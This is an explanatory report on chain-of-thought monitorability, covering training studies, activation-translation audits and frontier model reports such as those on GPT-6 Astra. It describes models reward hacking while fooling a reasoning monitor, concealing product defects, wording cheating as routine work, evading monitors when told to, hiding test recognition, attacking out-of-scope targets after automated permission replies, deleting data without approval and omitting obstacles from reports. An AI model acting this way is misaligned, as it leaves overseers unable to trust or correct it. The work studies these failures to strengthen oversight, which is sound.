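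*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with conflicting rewards, one for passing visible coding tests and one for satisfying a monitor of its reasoning. On new problems, 86.3% of its programs passed the visible tests but failed the full set. The monitor flagged 9 of these 663 programs (1.4%) and 3 of the 105 others (2.9%), so flagged programs were, if anything, less likely to be cheating. The researchers had trained three such models and kept the one that cheated most, so these figures describe a bad case rather than a typical one.

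The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". That advice applies more to rules about what the reasoning says than to rules about what language it is written in. A reward for legibility falls between the two, because a grader that gives high scores to clear and sensible reasoning may also come to give higher scores to reasoning with nothing alarming in it.

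### A faulty reward can be enough

A model's written reasoning may not stay informative even when the training reward doesn't depend on it. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on rewards that contradicted the prompt's instructions and did not depend on the reasoning. For comparison, they trained the same models on rewards that matched the instructions. A monitor then read the task and the chain of thought and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated aim.

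The table averages the results over the three models and uses the corrected form of g-mean²:

| Instruction | What the faulty reward favoured | Outputs that followed the faulty reward | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within a word limit | Answers over the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Score two answers that people liked equally | The answer from Google's Gemini | 98% | 0.02 |
| Write code that passes every test | Code that passes some tests and fails others | 62% | 0.16 |

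On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that followed the faulty reward. On the first task, the reasoning was mostly about keeping to the length limit, but the answers could be three times too long. Yan and Hewitt think models mainly reason about what the prompt asks, while training changes what they produce.

A model can write too much or favour one company's answers without planning to, so the necessity argument doesn't apply to these short, habitual behaviours. Anyone could also detect the long answers by counting words. The coding result is more worrying, but it varied so much between training runs that the average means little.

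Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward favours. They collect outputs that earned different rewards during training and ask a language model to guess what the reward favours. They keep the guess that most helps an untrained model earn reward, then add it to the prompts during training. Nobody has to know about the fault in the reward in advance. G-mean² rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on which form of the method they used, and the models began to write sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Developers who read the guess might also notice the fault and correct the reward.

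### Whether models can shape their reasoning on request

A model might also deliberately change its reasoning because it has been told that someone is reading it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) tests how well models can control their reasoning, using CoT-Control, a collection of over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model's CoT controllability is the share of attempts in which its reasoning follows the instruction.

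The researchers tested 13 reasoning models. The frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Automatically optimised prompts raised scores on familiar kinds of instructions, but most of the gain disappeared on new kinds.

Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the controllability of a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 fell by more than a factor of ten. If that holds for other models, training for results weakens the ability a model would need to deliberately disguise its reasoning.

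Longer reasoning could explain part of the drop, because a longer text has more chances to break a rule. *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a relationship from the CoT-Control research, in which controllability is proportional to length to the power of −0.368. Doubling the length then lowers controllability by about 22%, and the reasoning would have to become about 500 times longer to lower it tenfold. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The drop could also occur because a small model trained only on mathematics gets worse at following instructions of any kind, which would be less reassuring.

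OpenAI points out that a model's ability to reason in lowercase letters when asked is only a proxy for the important question of whether a model with harmful aims could hide them. Nobody knows why controllability is low or whether it will stay low. Low controllability also doesn't protect against training that rewards harmless-looking text, because a model that can't change its reasoning when asked may still learn to do so over thousands of training steps.

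Low controllability may also help explain why R1-Distill-Qwen-7B mostly ignored the instruction to reason in Swahili on harder problems.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

*Monitorability Is Trainable* examines whether training can restore monitorability after something has damaged it. Earlier attempts to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly brought limited and inconsistent gains, and this approach requires developers to know what they are looking for. The paper's method instead rewards reasoning that carries information about the output, whatever the output is.

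The idea comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and Y the property that a monitor is looking for, such as cheating. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt, then

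0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

A monitor can use written reasoning to detect cheating only if the reasoning contains information about the cheating and the monitor can interpret it. Reasoning in a private code could completely determine the output, and an outside monitor still couldn't understand it.

In practice, the trainers estimate how informative each chain of thought is about the model's output. The model answers a prompt several times, and each output oᵢ gets the score

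[log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all the chains k)] ÷ length of oᵢ.

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others, the average over all four is 0.3, and the bracket equals log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the bracket would be zero, because reading the chain would not help predict the output.

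The trainers cap the score for the most informative quarter of the chains, so the model gains most by improving its least informative ones. They also limit how much the model's outputs after a given chain of thought may differ from the original model's. This discourages private codes, since a model that gives old words new meanings will produce different outputs after them.

### Three damaged models

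For the first test, the researchers rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, for correct but shorter responses. They scored its reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4 introduced by Emmons and colleagues. The scale combines legibility with coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. On difficult science questions, 200 steps of this training lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. Monitorability training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the reduction. These percentages are approximate at best, because a separate comparison in the same paper lists the retrained model's science score as 3.47, no better than before monitorability training.

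The second was the Qwen model that had learned to satisfy a monitor while cheating. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Model | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass every test | Cheating flagged | Other programs flagged | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitorability training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| After, with no limit on outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
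| After, with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the limit has a higher g-mean², but it raises five times as many false alarms and solves fewer than half as many problems. Even with the limit, the monitor misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

Most of the improvement came from a change in the model's behaviour rather than from more candid reasoning about the same behaviour. When the original model wrote code from the retrained model's reasoning, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The new reasoning led to honest solutions that the original model could already write.

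The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that acted as a customer-service agent. It had learned from invented documents to conceal product defects, and then to make its reasoning about this less clear. After monitorability training, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%.

The method also helped with undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe answers, rose by 5 to 11 percentage points.

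Accuracy showed little sign of falling. An undamaged GPT-OSS-120B went from 50.4% to 49.6% on the science questions and from 77.9% to 80.8% on competition mathematics. But its reasoning on the science questions grew from about 71 sentences to 115 under the looser limit on outputs, so here too monitorability requires more computation. It is unknown whether the improvement would survive further training for results, which a self-improving system would certainly get.

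### Checking the text against the model's internal activity

All these tests depend on someone knowing what the model did. An auditor of a real system usually doesn't know, and needs a way to detect what the written reasoning leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, developed at Anthropic. It translates the numbers inside one layer of a model at one token into a few paragraphs of English.

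The translator is a copy of the model. A second copy reads the translation and tries to reconstruct the original numbers, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The researchers score the result as

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average).

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text preserves much of the information but not all of it.

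This training rewards only results, so the translator could score well using a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers then started the translator on ordinary summaries written by another model and added a KL penalty. The text stayed readable, although the writing got worse over time. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information was mostly in the plain meaning. Natural-language regularisation worked here, at least for this amount of training.

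The translations can reveal things that the model's own text omits. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method of tracing its internal activity gave the same result.

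A more serious omission is a model's recognition that it is in a safety test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and developers mostly notice the recognition when the model writes it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated Opus 4.6's internal activity at 50 random points in each response, and counted the response if any translation showed signs that the model had recognised a test. They counted more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the recognition in writing. It did so in more than 5% of responses on only one evaluation.

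Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translations showed signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions. In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate in real conversations with users was below 1%.

These rates don't measure how often the model recognised a test. Each response gives 50 chances for a false alarm, so a false alarm at one point in a thousand would produce a rate of about 5%. The low rate in real conversations is some evidence that false alarms are rarer than that. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. Comparisons between tests are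 therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The method can also miss what is plain in the text. In a scenario where the model could use blackmail, it wrote about being in a test more often than the translations indicated, probably because the 50 points rarely fell on the relevant passage. The translations also contain invented details, such as quotations that aren't in the conversation. Their broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur at several neighbouring points.

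In a trial audit, Anthropic gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the translations, and in less than 3% with other tools. Each translation takes hundreds of tokens, so translating every token of a long transcript is impractical, and an auditor has to choose which ones to translate.

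## What frontier models in use show

Researchers can retrain a small model under different conditions and compare the results, but nobody outside a frontier company can do this with its largest models. Evidence about those models comes from the companies' own reports and from outside testers, who often get only a few days and limited access. This evidence is less controlled than an experiment, but it covers models trained far more heavily for results, and some of it contradicts what researchers found in small models.

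### Wording that gets harder to follow

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported unusual vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Some later OpenAI models reason in clipped fragments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, includes samples of reasoning from Astra and two earlier models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had to answer the same physics question while alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 dropped pronouns and articles, as in "Need follow weird instruction", and Sol soon switched from sentences to a line of mathematical symbols. Sol may have done this to get around the instruction, so these samples aren't typical.

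The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also examined Astra's reasoning and found it more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5. Its testers could generally understand the text, but found more phrases whose meaning was unclear. They expect some of these would make sense to a reader with the right background, such as knowledge of OpenAI's categories for cybersecurity requests. They tested only single exchanges, but have early signs that the reasoning may become less legible in later turns of a long task.

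Compressed reasoning can still be in English, and a monitor with the right context can often fill in what is missing. Wording that makes an action sound more innocent than it is causes more difficulty. In one of OpenAI's tests, models get coding tasks with an incentive to break a rule. When Astra cheated, it often described its workaround as normal modularisation, the routine splitting of code into separate parts. Sol more openly described the same kind of step as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment. Rewarding consistent language or readable text wouldn't discourage descriptions like Astra's, because they are already in plain English and easy to follow.

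### The report about Astra's architecture

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation between one written word and the next. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Fortune (2026) notes that needing less computing power for each prompt is commercially appealing at a time when many businesses complain about the price of advanced models.

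Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was also alarmed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. If his figure is right, Astra still has to write down long chains of serial reasoning, which makes it very different from the fictional agents in *AI 2027* that pass vectors back to themselves.

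Even so, doubling a model's depth can greatly increase what it can solve without writing out its reasoning. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with the cup game, models needed about 4.8 more layers each time the list's length doubled. If that trend continued, going from 32 layers to 64 would let a model track a list about 100 times as long. The trend comes from small models trained on one puzzle, so this figure is only an illustration. Depth sets only an upper limit on unwritten reasoning, and a better-trained model may use the same number of layers much more effectively.

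AISI tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, by requiring an immediate answer. It estimates that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. The difference could come from extra depth, better initial training or both, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the architecture is responsible.

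### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought. The company ran its existing tests and varied what the monitor was given. Monitors given only the chain of thought generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, and so did monitors given the reasoning, actions and answers together. Monitors given only the actions and answers did better with Astra.

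Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's, and it more often writes nothing or almost nothing. On three tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. Having Astra reason for longer would probably recover some of the lost monitorability, but it would require more computation.

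Longer reasoning didn't close the gap on two other tests, one for destructive actions and one using health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged such influences more often than Sol's did. Someone who read only Astra's reasoning could therefore miss an influence that the answer disclosed.

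When told to evade monitors, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning on tasks that it has to work through at length in writing.

Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI used CoT-Control, which tests whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning while solving a problem, and AISI ran its own test:

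| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, AISI | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics without written reasoning, AISI | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compared chains of reasoning of similar length because longer ones are harder for a model to control. AISI likewise found that Astra's control over its reasoning falls considerably as the reasoning gets longer.

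Astra solved the physics question correctly while writing complete sentences in alternating capital and lowercase letters. On a trivia question about an official known as the "masked man on the white horse", Astra was told to think about anything other than the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the right answer. The question required only recall, so Astra didn't need to write any steps, but the example shows that a readable chain of thought can be unrelated to the answer.

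The change was quick. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control only 0.3% of its chains of thought at 10,000 characters. Models in the accompanying study were much better at controlling their final answers, succeeding between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. Astra's 60.9% falls within that range, so it controls its reasoning about as well as those models controlled their answers, although the tests aren't identical. In March, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

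### Is the architecture to blame?

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes, none of which is recurrent depth:

- Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these interactions, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
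- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Better initial training makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the rise in controllability in particular. Raschka also questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought.

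OpenAI's denial covers only Astra's control over what it writes. Most of the drop in monitorability came from Astra writing less, which probably depends less on that control than on how much the model can do without writing. Extra depth is an obvious way to increase that ability. OpenAI did find that controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning rose together, but the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other or that they share a cause.

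On 10 November, the company published a broader investigation, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Its researchers studied the same two properties and found different influences on each:

| Property | What can increase it |
|---|---|
| Solving problems without written reasoning | Lower perplexity in the base model, and some architectural changes |
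| Control over the chain of thought | Reinforcement learning, and training on data that models have generated |

This supports OpenAI's claim that architecture wasn't behind the rise in controllability. It also partly supports the critics, since architecture can increase how much a model does without writing. If Astra does use recurrent depth, that may have contributed to its shorter chains of thought, but the general finding doesn't show by how much.

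The finding about perplexity is more troubling for anyone who wants to keep AI systems readable, because the whole purpose of initial training is to reduce perplexity, which means predicting text better. A developer can decide not to loop a model's layers, but not improving its predictions would sacrifice one of the main sources of capability. The researchers conclude that as models get more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

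They call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia, which summarised the work, reports that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at getting around monitoring. A high controllability score therefore warns that a model might be able to evade monitoring, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would succeed.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo's alarm doesn't depend entirely on what caused Astra's results. Hashim describes critics who think no company should take any step that might weaken monitorability, so that a norm forms against sacrificing it for performance. Pachocki's factor of two applies to current models, and later ones could exceed it. In published experiments such as the SMELT team's, the saving from looping is attractive but fairly modest. If frontier models behave similarly, companies could agree on a limit without giving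 up much, though any company that adopted it alone would lose some ground.

### Reinforcement learning can have opposite effects

OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control its reasoning rose markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. This conflicts with one of the more reassuring findings from March, that reinforcement learning on mathematics made a small OLMo 3 model much less able to control its reasoning. The November study lists reinforcement learning among the things that can increase this ability.

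Both results could be right, because the models were trained very differently. The OLMo model trained on mathematics problems with a program checking the answers, and nothing in that task rewards following odd instructions about style. A frontier model also learns to follow detailed instructions, work with other agents and write for people. It may apply those skills to its chain of thought even without being rewarded for it. Pachocki's point about the blurred boundary between reasoning and communication fits this explanation, but testing it would require an experiment that varied the kind of task.

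Whatever the reason, the small model's result no longer supports a general claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to control. In OpenAI's two earlier training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little, but a later model may not follow the same pattern. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in controllability in future runs.

### When graders read the reasoning by accident

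Pachocki writes that since its first reasoning model, o1-preview, OpenAI has tried to reward results without supervising the reasoning. A model trained this way has no direct incentive to hide a bad motive in its chain of thought. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their models on it.

OpenAI didn't always keep to its rule. During reinforcement learning, language models called graders read an attempt and give it a score that affects the reward. OpenAI built a system to detect training on chains of thought and found that some graders had been able to read them while several recent models were being trained. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, which responded with a review. Redwood's *A review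 of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for a smaller related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again saw no effect on monitorability.

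The Redwood reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He still worries about things that a model rarely mentions. The affected grader scores 1.5% of attempts. If a model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the score each time, it would penalize only 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) This would barely change average scores, and might not show up in the usual monitorability tests. But over a very large training run, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal.

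He puts the chance that the models learned to suppress something like this at roughly 3%. OpenAI staff told him they thought his scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Even if the models did learn this, a monitor could probably still catch a harmful plan that the model had to work out in writing. Developers would mainly lose an early sign that the model had bad goals, before it acted on them.

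This is hard to rule out because nobody knows how much training it takes for such a weak pressure to have an effect. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had. The properties it examined, which included how confident the reasoning sounds, didn't change substantially. The reviewer finds this persuasive for those properties but thinks that mentions of bad goals could disappear faster.

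He also thinks other causes could matter more than these accidents. A company could lose monitorability through them even if it never broke its rule against grading reasoning. Rewarding a model's output can change the style of its reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on text from earlier ones, so a new model may inherit reasoning that is already hard to monitor. The November finding that model-generated data can increase controllability strengthens that concern.

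### What the reasoning still reveals

Astra's chain of thought remains useful evidence, especially about decisions that the model makes openly. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. AISI examined a set of attempts in which this was more likely. Astra considered the scope in its reasoning every time, but often violated it anyway. In some cases it asked for permission, received only an automated message, recognised it as automated in its reasoning, and proceeded. An auditor who saw only Astra's actions could not tell that it had noticed the limit before violating it.

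Written reasoning can also show that a model suspects it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour weak evidence. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo therefore gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it saw. If models stopped writing down such suspicions, testers would have less evidence for doubting a good result. Anthropic's translations of internal activity suggest that models already recognise some tests without writing this down.

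OpenAI argues that Astra's better behaviour makes up for some of the loss in monitorability. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, and its monitor found serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra might have received fewer flags only because it is harder to monitor. But many of the serious cases involved visible actions, such as deleting data without approval, and monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol in the monitorability tests. The improvement is therefore probably real for conspicuous misbehaviour. The comparison is much weaker evidence about subtle problems, such as deliberately doing poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

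Outside testers see less than OpenAI does. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. The public interface provides summaries of the reasoning, but AISI found that it left out up to 80% of these summaries on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, so customers who wanted to monitor their own agents would have had little to read.

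Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers around the start of October, including *Chain of Thought Monitorability*'s lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had apparently raised concerns about keeping AI systems legible. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but they depend heavily on people inside the company being willing to report problems.

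### GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly deployed model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

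Zvi thinks OpenAI has no apparent plan to reverse the decline, and that its chain-of-thought monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. He accepts that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. His claim about the lack of a plan is too strong, since OpenAI had listed several research plans in September, including monitors that read a model's internal activity and training that encourages monitorability without teaching concealment. But the new model's results don't suggest that this research had solved the problem by November.

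The self-improvement rating makes the decline more serious. A model that helps develop its successors can write their training data, and OpenAI's study links such data to greater control over reasoning. It can also help improve initial training, which increases what the next model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported these as separate influences, and nobody has measured them over several rounds of self-improvement. If they reinforce each other, reasoning would become least informative in the systems people most need to audit.

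### What developers have promised

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak and colleagues, recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, but its recommendation didn't commit their employers to anything. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice turns the paper's call for developers to evaluate and report monitorability into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

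Google DeepMind researchers have published a rubric for scoring chains of thought and suggested that developers track the results. Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought, and has published methods for checking what a model's text leaves out. These contributions are useful, but they don't commit either company to stop if the measurements get worse.

OpenAI has gone further in reporting. In April 2026, it released many of its monitorability tests so that other developers could use them, and added results for models as far back as o1 to its existing system cards. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use, inside the company and for customers. It also says it has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning. Without that reasoning, a monitor could read only the model's actions.

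OpenAI's most important promise is in the Astra system card, where it says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company did not specify the limit in that passage, but promised more detail on its approach in the following months. Two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did worse on some of the relevant tests. Outsiders cannot judge whether that release kept the promise unless OpenAI publishes a figure for the limit.
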